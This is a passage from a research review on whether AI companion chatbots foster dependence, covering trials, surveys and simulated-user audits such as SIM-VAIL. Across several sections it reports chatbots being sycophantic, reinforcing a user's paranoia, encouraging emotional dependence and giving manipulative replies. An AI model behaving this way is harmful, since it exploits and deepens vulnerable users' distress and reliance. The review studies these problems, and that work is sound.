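The Replika group did report a stronger desire to connect than the word-game players after one week and after two, at about 1.95 against 1.5 on a five-point scale, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. But participants were asked only whether they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", and some may have been thinking of Replika.

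People with a stronger desire to connect on the first day, before they knew which activity they would get, also went on to see Replika as more human-like (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness on the first day did not predict this (0.03). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that a loneliness scale misses motivation, because someone can be lonely and have given up on company. If so, studies that use loneliness as their only measure of vulnerability may overlook the people most open to a bond with a chatbot.

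Among the word-game players, desire to connect barely predicted anthropomorphism (a correlation of 0.07). A rough test suggests that the gap between the two correlations is unlikely to be due to chance. This is a small piece of evidence for the interaction explanation, since the same desire had different consequences depending on the product. However, crosswords give people little to anthropomorphise, and seeing a chatbot as human-like is not dependence. Participants who saw Replika as more human-like also thought it had helped their relationships more, but their social health scores were no different.

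Guingrich and Graziano also compared 31 more vulnerable people in the Replika group with 47 less vulnerable ones, classifying them by mental health, loneliness, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism. The more vulnerable people did not report a greater impact on their relationships, but with groups this small, the test would probably have missed all but a large difference.

In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who responded said they had continued using the app after the trial ended, compared with 62% of the word-game players who responded about their game. This is good evidence that Replika doesn't quickly become a habit for most people, but weaker evidence about rare cases of problematic dependence. Even if the researchers had checked all 65 Replika users in the follow-up for it and found no cases, the true rate among such people could still be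 as high as about 4.5%.

### Attachment without a rise in dependence

One of these studies, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), did use a dependence scale. The researchers asked 89 people to use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for social and emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. Another 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The researchers balanced the groups by gender, previous AI use and mental health.

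Attachment to the AI rose by 33 percentage points more in the first group than in the second. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because attachment was measured with a single statement rated from 1 to 5. Someone who moves from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("disagree") shows a rise of 100% while still denying any attachment. The confidence interval is also wide, from 2 to 64 points. One of the five activities the researchers suggested was trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the AI, so some participants were attached because they had followed that suggestion.

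Even so, some participants formed strong attachments. By the end, 40% of the group agreed that they felt attached. One participant, who had used ChatGPT mainly for a podcast before the study, wrote, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

Scores on the dependence scale, which covers over-reliance, excessive use, withdrawal, loss of control and harm to other activities, did not rise more in the group assigned to emotional conversations. About 15% of each group had at least one of these symptoms at the end. Five weeks of emotional conversations raised attachment without a detectable rise in dependence, which supports the distinction between the two. But the study was too small to rule out a modest effect on dependence, and about a quarter of participants dropped out.

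In the group assigned to emotional conversations, withdrawal symptoms rose 0.51 points more on a four-point scale among people who had already been using AI more than once a week than among infrequent users, but their attachment rose less. This could mean that withdrawal comes more from habit than from affection, as in Dana's case. The result could also be due to chance, because Chandra and colleagues tested many combinations of traits, tools and outcomes.

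### Taking the chatbot away

Trials that introduce people to a chatbot show only what happens to new users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied sustained use by taking AI away from people who already used it. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for a randomly assigned period of either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked for messages sent from other devices. Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that the team wanted to examine sustained use because AI assistants were already common when it planned the study.

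Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the break. People in that group also met more people face to face. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. These effects of taking a break from ChatGPT are consistent with the French finding, although 84% of these participants used it mostly for productivity. An assistant can apparently replace some human contact even when people don't use it as a companion.

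The trial is also an indirect test of dependence. If regular users were dependent, two weeks without AI should have upset them, but their emotional state did not differ significantly from that of the one-day group. Problematic use at the follow-up did not differ significantly either. But Zhao and colleagues enrolled only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and anyone who panics when the service goes down, as Owen did, would probably have refused.

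The effect on loneliness was larger for people with older accounts, but it did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. Trials that have new users try a chatbot for a few weeks may therefore miss effects that take years to build up.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Assigned activity | Comparison | Loneliness | Closest measure of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | Personal AI conversations, 28 days | Life as usual | Higher | Price of giving up AI for a week |
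| Li and colleagues | Supportive chatbot, 14 days | Journal or human peer | Same as journal, higher than with peer | Keeping up the routine afterwards |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika, 21 days | Word games | No significant difference | Keeping up the routine afterwards |
| Chandra and colleagues | Emotional conversations, five weeks | Life as usual | Not tracked | Dependence scale |
| Zhao and colleagues | No AI, 14 days | No AI, one day | Lower | Problematic use at follow-up |

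Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the trials compared chatbot use with. Ten minutes with Replika may be no worse than ten minutes of Wordle, but both may be worse than phoning a sister. In the French trial, participants added a daily conversation to their normal routines, and it could displace other activities. In Li's trial, every group had a daily task, so any harm from having a daily task would not show up as a difference between the chatbot and journal groups.

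The effects may also depend on the product. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students at three US universities used Flourish for six weeks, and their loneliness fell faster than a control group's. Flourish is the wellbeing app that made no manipulative replies in the farewell study, and its chatbot steers conversations towards short exercises based on wellbeing research. The French participants mostly had to work out for themselves what to talk about. The design explanation predicts differences like this, but the trials also differed in country, age group and length, so the product may not be the cause.

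Loneliness is a poor measure of dependence. Someone could become less lonely because of a companion and be unable to give it up, or become lonelier and easily delete the app.

### People who never asked for a companion

Random assignment keeps existing differences between users and non-users from biasing the results, but it also gives companions to people who may never want one. The average effect across all adults is a poor guide to the effect on those who do. Suppose that 5% of adults would seek out a companion, and that a fifth of those would become dependent. That would mean ten cases among 1,000 randomly chosen adults, but fewer than one among the 78 people who completed the Replika condition. A trial can therefore find no harm even if the product seriously harms its actual customers. Paying people to talk to a chatbot also makes it a chore, so they have good reason to stop when the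 payments end.

Choice can affect the benefits as well. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that AI support is better only when people choose it, but that it shifts their preferences even when they don't. Shi and Fang (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, describe a study in which people talked to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preference for seeking support from humans fell by 10.3%, and their preference for AI rose by 11.6%. People with no initial interest in a companion may therefore develop some, though preferring an AI's support falls far short of being unable to do without it.

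A better test would recruit people who are about to download a companion app and randomly assign some of them to wait a few months. Everyone would want the app, so any difference in dependence between the groups would come from using it. Researchers could also measure loneliness and the desire to connect before anyone started, and see whether those who scored highest were the ones who later struggled to stop.

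## Surveys and long-term studies of who becomes dependent

Trials that assign chatbots at random include few people who were already looking for a companion. Surveys can reach those people, including some who have used a companion for years, and supply most of the evidence for the vulnerability explanation. But the companion may already have changed people by the time they fill in a questionnaire.

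Diel and colleagues found that problematic chatbot use is correlated with symptoms of poor mental health. Dagnino and colleagues also listed loneliness, social anxiety, anxious attachment and youth among the correlates of dependence. The evidence is much stronger for some of these traits than for others, and much of it is about who uses companions rather than who becomes dependent on them.

### Loneliness

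Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026, according to Antipov (2026), in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*. A third had used AI as a companion, and they reported more loneliness than the rest. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, quotes the researchers' warning that they can't tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explains both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least roughly four in five companion users did too.

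Older adults in Guangzhou showed the opposite pattern. For *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Lifeng Chen and colleagues surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in spring 2026. The 168 who talked to AI for company or reassurance had fewer human ties than the others but were less lonely. Their loneliness scores were 1.175 points lower on a scale from 3 to 9, after the researchers adjusted for human ties, health, income, recent bereavement and other circumstances.

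The gap in loneliness between AI users and non-users in Guangzhou is about 0.7 standard deviations. When Zhao and colleagues had regular ChatGPT users stop for two weeks, loneliness fell by only 0.10. Chatbots are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the Guangzhou users may well have differed from non-users before they started. For example, they were better educated and more confident with smartphones. The Guangzhou researchers adjusted for both differences, but had no record of how lonely people had been earlier or why some of them took up AI.

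Among the 168 users, those who depended more on the chatbot were lonelier. The researchers measured dependence with four statements, including "I find it difficult to stop or limit my conversations with AI". Each extra point on the five-point dependence scale was associated with 0.752 more points of loneliness, whereas frequency of use had no clear association with loneliness. If the researchers had asked only whether people used a companion, they would have grouped more and less dependent users together and missed this difference.

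In a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes similarly found that usage did not directly predict loneliness, but problematic use, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) and the size of people's social networks did. They treated problematic use as a predictor of loneliness, whereas the vulnerability explanation proposes that loneliness leads to problematic use, and a correlation from a single survey is consistent with either order.

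Pooling the surveys doesn't resolve the conflict. In *General-Purpose LLM Chatbots as Informal Step-0 Support*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2025) combined four of them, with 3,325 participants, and found no significant link between chatbot use and social connectedness, a category that includes loneliness and perceived support. The estimate was −0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.75 to 0.55, so a strong link in either direction remains possible. Differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for 99.8% of the variation in their results, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group of users.

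Wei and colleagues also pooled four experiments and found a very large benefit of 1.29 standard deviations, but the experiments had only 174 participants in total, and the result depended heavily on individual studies. The much larger French trial later found that personal conversations with AI made people lonelier.

### Few human ties

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 1,131 American adults recruited through an online panel. All had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, and about half had used it for over a year. Of the participants, 237 donated their chat histories for an extra $20, giving the researchers 464,687 messages.

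The researchers measured companionship in three ways, with very different results. When asked their main reason for using chatbots, only 11.8% of users named companionship. A language model classified how people described their relationship with their favourite character, and 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Language models also summarised and classified the donated conversations, and 92.9% of donors had at least one that counted as companionship. Some of those conversations were role-play, so a love scene in a story may be weak evidence of what the user wanted from the chatbot.

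| How the researchers identified companionship | Link with having more people to confide in | Link with well-being | Change in the well-being link with more self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated main purpose | −0.03 | −0.48 | −0.38 |
| Description of the relationship | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.32 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of donated conversations | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.27 | No estimate |

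The first row supports the vulnerability explanation, since people with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to name companionship as their purpose. But the link is weak, at about three percentage points for each standard deviation of network size. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who named companionship. Single people were slightly less likely to name it than people with partners, which surprised the researchers.

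The link did not appear in the donated chats, where people with few confidants did not have a detectably larger share of companionship conversations than anyone else. This could be because the group was small and donors chose which chats to share. It could also be that people with plenty of friends come to confide in a character without thinking of that as their reason for using the app.

Among companion users in the Guangzhou survey, those with fewer human ties were more dependent (a correlation of −0.298). This evidence is more direct than that from Zhang and colleagues, who did not measure dependence, but the correlation leaves about 90% of the variation in dependence unexplained.

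The two surveys gave conflicting results on whether companionship goes with better or worse outcomes for people with few ties. In Guangzhou, among people with relatively few ties, users were 1.61 points less lonely than non-users; among people with many, the difference was 0.67 points. A chatbot may help more when someone has nobody else to talk to, but Chen and colleagues point out that people with many friends also had less loneliness to lose, which could produce the same pattern. On Character.AI, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that network size changed the link between companionship and well-being. A statistical comparison favoured the simpler model, which left out any such effect, by about 6.5 to 1.

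For overall use, the preprint's tables show higher well-being among more intense users, and the link was stronger for people with small networks. For each standard deviation of intensity, well-being was about 0.36 higher among people whose network size was one standard deviation below average, and 0.14 higher among those one standard deviation above. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which covers the study's publication in *Nature Human Behaviour*, instead states that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks. Zhang and colleagues interpret the preprint's figures as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of human ties. The figures are consistent with both this interpretation and a stronger link between use and well-being among people with small networks, but they don't establish causation.

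### Confiding in a chatbot

People who used Character.AI for companionship had lower well-being by all three measures. When the researchers identified companionship use by people's stated purpose, the link was stronger among those who disclosed more about themselves and those who used chatbots more intensively. Neither difference was significant when the researchers identified companionship use in other ways.

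Low well-being may come before heavy disclosure to a chatbot, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and the conversations suggest why. Among those with the most disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. In one example, a user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Someone with that history is likely to have low well-being for reasons that long predate the app, and also has more to disclose. Confiding in software might also make people feel worse, perhaps because it can't confide in return.

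These results also don't test the interaction explanation, even though they show a form of moderation, because disclosure and intensity are both user behaviors and the study did not compare products or features.

### Anxiety, age and anthropomorphism

Attachment anxiety, the fear of being left, is a plausible cause of dependence, but it is hard to separate from dependence in a questionnaire because a person who worries about separation in general will probably also report distress at separation from a chatbot. The link with anxious attachment in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* is even weaker evidence of a cause, because it concerned anxiety about the AI itself. To show that anxious people become dependent, researchers would need to measure people's anxiety about partners and friends before they start using a companion.

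It is similarly unclear whether social anxiety comes before chatbot use or results from it. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes two opposite ways that support from AI could affect a student over three rounds of surveys. It might comfort a lonely student directly, or it might be so undemanding that conversations with people come to feel more uncomfortable, which could make the student lonelier. If the second path is real, some of the social anxiety that surveys find in dependent users results from using the chatbot.

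The evidence on age is mixed. More than half of the studies in Dagnino and colleagues' review sampled students, who are mostly close in age. Among the adults on Character.AI, age did not predict who named companionship as their purpose, but older users used chatbots slightly more intensively. Gallup surveyed only people aged 22 or under, so it can't compare them with older people, but it found large differences among them. Those with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. Almost half of Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

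Most surveys measure anthropomorphism only after people have used a chatbot, when its manner may already have shaped their answers, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A tendency to anthropomorphise would have to show up before people used the chatbot, for example in how they talk about their cars. Guingrich and Graziano came closer by measuring, on the first day of their trial, how much people wanted to connect, although that desire is not the same as a tendency to anthropomorphise.

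### Which comes first

Surveying the same people repeatedly helps researchers learn whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Suppose Owen fills in a questionnaire in January and another in May. He might be unusually lonely in January and use a chatbot more by May, or use a chatbot more in January and be lonelier by May. With enough people and enough rounds, researchers can estimate how strongly each one predicts later changes in the other.

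Long-term studies need to account for how lonely each person was at the start. Lonely people tend to stay lonely, so if they already used chatbots more in January, their January use would predict loneliness in May even if it had no effect. The studies therefore need to test whether January use still predicts May loneliness after adjusting for January loneliness.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Dunn also worked on the trial in which students texted a peer or a chatbot. Half of the adults surveyed lived in the UK, 28% in the US, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia, and the average age was 40 (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Only 979 people completed all four surveys, and another 466 completed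 three.

In each survey, people reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, including companionship and regular social conversation as well as advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use in each wave, and average use did not change significantly over the year. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) gives a similar figure, 27%, for emotional or social use among American adults online.

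Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, and the answer depended on which one they used:

| Measure | Did loneliness predict later chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict later loneliness? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes, according to Hedrih | Yes |
| Broader scale of social connection | Yes | No significant link |

The abstract mentions only the second link for the single question, but Hedrih describes both.

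The two measures may capture different things, since someone can see the same friends every week and still start to feel more alone. The disagreement could also be statistical. Folk and Dunn describe the broader scale as more stable, and if people's scores barely move in four months, there is little change for chatbot use to predict, so a real effect could easily go unnoticed.

The single question could mislead in the opposite direction. A person's answer depends partly on how they feel that day, so it measures how isolated they have been imperfectly, and adjusting for it only partly accounts for earlier isolation. If isolated people use chatbots more, their chatbot use will reflect some of the isolation left unaccounted for, and it may then seem to predict later isolation without causing any.

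The link from loneliness to later use is the better supported of the two because it appeared with both measures. Compensatory use theory would predict this link. But it concerns ordinary social use, and the study did not measure whether anyone became distressed without the chatbot or tried to give it up.

The surveys also covered major events, such as moving home, becoming a parent or going through a breakup. None of these predicted more chatbot use, which counts against a simple version of the theory. People felt less connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more. If Dana's use began with her divorce, she wasn't typical of the people in this study.

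The timing is also less exact than the design suggests. Each survey covered the previous four months, so the researchers can't tell whether loneliness or chatbot use came first within that period. If Owen's loneliness and chatbot use increase each other over a few days, both will show up in the same survey. Another change, such as an illness, could also lead first to more chatbot use and later to more isolation. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

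Other studies also provide evidence that use increases loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts less human interaction and, through that, lower well-being. The French trial and the study of a two-week break from ChatGPT, which both used random assignment, provide similar evidence.

### From predictor to cause

If using an AI companion makes people lonelier, the product causes some of the loneliness that surveys find among dependent users. Comparing dependent users with the general public can also mislead. Suppose that 60% of an app's users are lonely, compared with 20% of the public, and that 5% of users become dependent whether they are lonely or not. Then 60% of dependent users will be lonely, three times the rate in the public, even though loneliness affected only who downloaded the app and not which users became dependent. The right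 comparison is between dependent users and other users, as in Guangzhou.

Even that comparison leaves out people who have stopped using the app. Zhang and colleagues recruited only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month, so their sample excludes a lonely person who tried it for a week and then found company elsewhere. If many lonely people leave like that, a survey of those who remain will overstate how much loneliness raises the risk of dependence.

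Shared wording can inflate correlations further. Three of the six items in Zhang and colleagues' well-being score cover loneliness, social support and belonging, so people with few friends score lower partly by definition. Chen and colleagues avoided this by not mentioning isolation or lack of company in their dependence scale. However, one of their statements describes difficulty managing one's emotions without AI, and people distressed for any reason may be more inclined to agree with it.

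Even if loneliness causes dependence, most lonely users won't become dependent. In Guangzhou, the correlation between loneliness and dependence was 0.396. If both scores follow a bell curve, about one in five of the loneliest quarter of users would be among the most dependent tenth, compared with one in ten users overall. About half of the most dependent tenth would come from outside the loneliest quarter. The scoping review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* classes dependency-like use as documented in some subgroups but not yet quantified as a causal effect across the population.

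A trait such as loneliness can also predict dependence on a product only where that product is available. Lonely people today have options other than AI companions. Six in ten of Gallup's respondents often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and those who do so rated it about as helpful as seeing friends in person. Some of them might become dependent on a companion if they tried one, while others might already be dependent on online videos. If vulnerability explains dependence, the same people should struggle with either. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people across different products.

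The surveys here mostly can't separate the effects of chatbot design from those of user vulnerability. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' sample used Character.AI, so the study can't compare platforms, while the broader surveys group together people who use very different chatbots.

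## Tests of whether model and user tendencies reinforce each other

Testing the interaction explanation requires knowing both how a model treats a particular kind of user and how that treatment affects the user. Surveys measure users but rarely record what the chatbot wrote to them, while experiments on model behaviour control what the chatbot writes but mostly report averages across all participants. Researchers have looked for feedback loops mainly in simulated conversations. They have used surveys and trials to look for moderation, in which a user's characteristics change how the chatbot affects them.

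### The argument for a loop

In a *folie à deux*, two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue that a user and a chatbot can do something similar. Two of them work in UK mental health clinics, where they have seen signs of this in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

Their first premise is that chatbots agree with users and adapt to them. Chatbots agree because they are trained on ratings, and raters tend to prefer replies that fit what they already believe. Chatbots also tend to back down too easily when a user objects. They adapt without further training, since each reply depends on the conversation so far.

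The second premise is that people seek confirmation, reason their way towards comforting conclusions and attribute minds to machines. Someone who sees the chatbot as a caring and knowledgeable friend may treat its agreement as independent evidence. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge there is little direct evidence that this happens. They cite a study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent was a better predictor of how far people's beliefs shifted than seeing it as conscious.

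The model's and the user's tendencies strengthen each other. The user states a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user restates it with more confidence. That stronger statement then becomes part of the text that shapes the chatbot's next reply.

The last premise is that nothing interrupts the exchange. A friend might get bored, disagree or contact the user's family. Developers mostly test chatbots in short conversations, and their filters detect overt danger, such as talk of suicide, but miss gradual drift. A user who dislikes a reply can start a new chat, and someone with social anxiety may come to prefer the chatbot to the people who would have contradicted it. Whether this premise holds depends on the product. Companies can build in interruptions, and GPT-5 already challenged delusions more than its predecessors did.

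Dohnány and colleagues tested whether a user's paranoia and a chatbot's reinforce each other by having two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk for ten turns. One played the user, an employee whose team had gone to lunch without them and whose level of paranoia varied between runs. The other played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's in the next message (a coefficient of 0.450), and the chatbot's predicted the user's (0.374). Both figures account for how paranoid each side already was.

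Even if the user and chatbot each make the other more paranoid, their paranoia may not keep escalating. If the user's paranoia rises by one point, the chatbot's rises by about 0.45, which then raises the user's by only about 0.17 (0.45 × 0.374). An effect this small fades unless much of each side's paranoia also carries over from one turn to the next. In a simple model where the same fraction carries over for both, paranoia escalates without limit only if that fraction is above about 0.59.

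The researchers also told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so part of the effect being tested was built into the simulation. The simulated user was a language model too, and it adapts to a conversation for the same reason the chatbot does. The researchers acknowledge that the results can show how GPT-4o-mini responds to a paranoid user but little about human thinking, and they describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

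### From delusion to dependence

A chatbot can strengthen a delusion by agreeing with it because a delusion is a belief, but dependence is not. Dana's beliefs about her app may be accurate, and she still depends on it. She deletes it because she knows it is bad for her, then reinstalls it.

The argument applies best to a user's belief that the chatbot understands them as nobody else does, a belief that can feed dependence. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to strengthen this belief too, and the user's attachment with it. But they suggest that clinicians ask about dependence separately. One question is whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people questioned. Another is whether the patient could live without the chatbot and has felt distressed when unable to use it.

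Dependence can also grow through relief. Suppose Owen gets a curt email from his manager and asks a chatbot whether he is about to be fired. It replies that managers are often just busy, and he feels better for a minute. Then he remembers a missed meeting and asks about that. By the fourth turn, he has asked for comfort several times, and the chatbot offers it sooner and asks fewer questions. By the seventh, he has no new facts and is rephrasing the same question. In the ninth, he writes that nothing else calms him down, and the chatbot replies that it will always be there, so in the tenth he tells it he'll be back tonight.

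A judge who rated Owen's anxiety in each message might see nothing wrong, because his fear eases after each reply and returns before the next question instead of climbing steadily, as the simulated employee's paranoia could. A ten-turn test also can't detect if Owen starts coming back sooner and over smaller worries, because these changes, which matter most for dependence, happen between conversations.

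Owen could become dependent even if the chatbot never changed, as in the I-PACE model. To demonstrate a two-way loop, researchers would need to show that reliance grows faster with a chatbot that adapts to its user than with one whose manner stays fixed. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that people felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic chatbot over three weeks. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations and started each session unchanged, so the growth probably came mostly from the users.

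### How chatbots treat different simulated users

A much larger simulation covers dependence as well as delusion. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims. The aims included getting reassurance, getting permission for something risky and making the chatbot a main source of emotional support. They call the method SIM-VAIL, short for simulated vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops.

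Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. Each profile talked three times to each of nine chatbots: Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama-3.1-70B, the model Kirk and colleagues had steered. This produced 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another Claude model rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary users get bad replies.

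Average scores varied widely between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. When GPT-5 played the users and judged the replies instead, Claude's average rose to 1.9. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok.

The replies also varied with the user's vulnerability and aim. They were most concerning for users with psychosis or mania, less so for those with depression or insecure attachment, and least concerning for those with OCD. Seeking dependence was among the three aims that drew the worst replies, and these conversations deteriorated earlier and more sharply than most. Simulated users with the same aims but no vulnerability got significantly better replies.

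Weilnhammer and colleagues emphasise that the effect of a vulnerability depended on the user's aim. For example, users with OCD mostly got safe replies, except when they sought dependence or help with a risky plan. But vulnerability and aim are both features of the user, so this finding does not test whether user and model tendencies reinforce each other. By a rough calculation from the reported test statistics, the choice of chatbot accounts for about 29% of the variation in scores, the user's profile for about 32%, and the particular pairing of the two for about 10%. The rest is variation between repeated runs. As Lewontin's argument implies, these shares apply only to this set of models and profiles.

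Much of the pairing effect comes from some chatbots' behaviour depending more on the user than others'. A user's vulnerability mattered a great deal with some chatbots but hardly at all with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was safe with nearly everyone. This is moderation in the model's behaviour. Both Grok models and Llama were concerning with most users, and the other five chatbots varied more with the user's profile. These results suggest that developers can remove most of the extra risk to vulnerable users, at least as this judge measured it.

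The researchers also tested the loop by changing single messages. In about 500 conversations, they found the first reply that scored 7 or more on the ten-point scale and reran the conversation from that point. When they softened the user's message just before that reply, the chatbot's new reply was clearly less concerning. When they replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one, its later replies scored about 0.4 points lower, a small difference that lasted for all five turns they followed. This second effect may not have depended on the user's messages, because a chatbot's earlier replies are part of its input and it can continue in the same manner.

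### Empathy as a trade-off

SIM-VAIL rated 13 aspects of mental health risk. Ratings for encouraging dependence, supporting avoidance and giving too much reassurance tended to rise together, partly independently of ratings for harms such as endorsing violence. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore warn that fixing one problem could worsen another. For example, making a chatbot more empathetic might make it less likely to help with something harmful but more likely to foster emotional dependence.

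They did not test that example, but it fits the steering trial, where a warmer manner increased separation distress. It also means a developer who tracks a single safety score could miss a rise in dependence. If Owen told a chatbot that he wanted to drive to his manager's house at midnight, a very tender reply might keep him at home, which would count as a success in most safety tests, but it might also convince him that only the chatbot can calm him.

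### Replies to real people in distress

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how chatbots respond to real users who disclose something vulnerable, using about 47,000 messages. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated 145 conversations. The other 386 came from a study in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to GPT-4.1, with memory that carried over between sessions.

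Chu and colleagues used a language model to sort each user message into one of five categories, such as distress about an outside event or asking for help, and each reply into one of seven, such as advice, validation or a follow-up question. They then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that best explain a series of choices. Overall, the method's estimates predicted new conversations about as well as simple counts of replies did.

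When users were distressed, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, whereas Replika mostly asked questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its data combined many user-created characters. GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over the four weeks. When users expressed inner distress, the share of its replies that asked one fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The share that set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere rose by about 4 points a week. The mix of topics and moods that users brought did not detectably change, so it doesn't explain the trend.

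This is some of the best evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can change over weeks with the same people, as a feedback loop requires. Most of the rise came from the chatbot setting boundaries and making referrals, and only 8% came from disagreement with the user, so the change was not towards more comfort. Chu and colleagues interpret this as the chatbot gradually disengaging from people in distress. But more frequent referrals to other people could make dependence less likely for someone like Owen.

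Chu and colleagues also compared users by depression, anxiety and loneliness. When users described distress about outside events, GPT-4.1 asked high-risk users follow-up questions less often than it asked other users, by 27 percentage points. Replika instead asked high-risk users more questions about their inner distress and agreed less with their beliefs. If these differences are real, different products respond to the same vulnerability in opposite ways. But some groups were tiny, and none of the differences by risk or by attachment to the chatbot passed the researchers' strictest statistical test, so they call these differences exploratory.

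### What simulated users cannot show

A simulation can show how a model treats a certain type of user, but not how that treatment affects a person. A language model playing Owen can't lose sleep, stop phoning a brother, or try and fail to delete the app. If it writes that it can't cope without the chatbot, that isn't evidence of dependence, because it was instructed to play the role.

Simulated users also stick to their role, whereas real users get annoyed and might close the app, which would end the loop. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which analysed conversations with real companion users, describes someone who told Replika about a spouse's infidelity. Replika responded by asking about the user's name, and the user angrily told it to "pretend [to be] human for once".

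Clinicians judged 80% of SIM-VAIL's simulated messages to be broadly plausible or genuine, but plausible messages can still be uncommon. For example, one simulated user with depression was instructed to hint that the chatbot was the only one who listened. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, such claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs appeared in just five transcripts (6.9%). A simulation built around such claims may show how a model responds to the people at greatest risk, but not how common they are.

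In the simulations, most models responded differently depending on the user's state. If every model had treated distressed and contented users alike, that would have been evidence against a reinforcing loop, because the chatbot would not have been contributing to it. The simulations leave open how people respond to the models in turn. The models in SIM-VAIL all date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers tested them without the memory and system prompts that companion apps add.

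### Loneliness and need satisfaction in China

Most studies of moderation in people have been surveys. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 666 adults recruited from online communities of companion users in China. Its dependence scale comes closer than most to measuring problematic dependence, with items on failed attempts to cut down, distress without the companion and choosing it over real people, though it also has a milder item about feeling understood.

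The researchers expected the link between need satisfaction (feeling free, connected and capable when talking to the companion) and dependence to be stronger in lonelier people, and in the full sample it was. Each additional standard deviation of need satisfaction went with about 0.23 standard deviations more dependence among people one standard deviation below average in loneliness, and about 0.41 among people one standard deviation above. The link grew by 0.086 for each standard deviation of loneliness (the interaction coefficient). Loneliness alone had almost no link with dependence (0.016) after the researchers accounted for the other factors.

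The result looks much weaker when divided by platform:

| Users | Number | Interaction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 666 | 0.086 | 0.026 to 0.146 |
| Five named companion platforms together | 583 | 0.057 | −0.007 to 0.121 |
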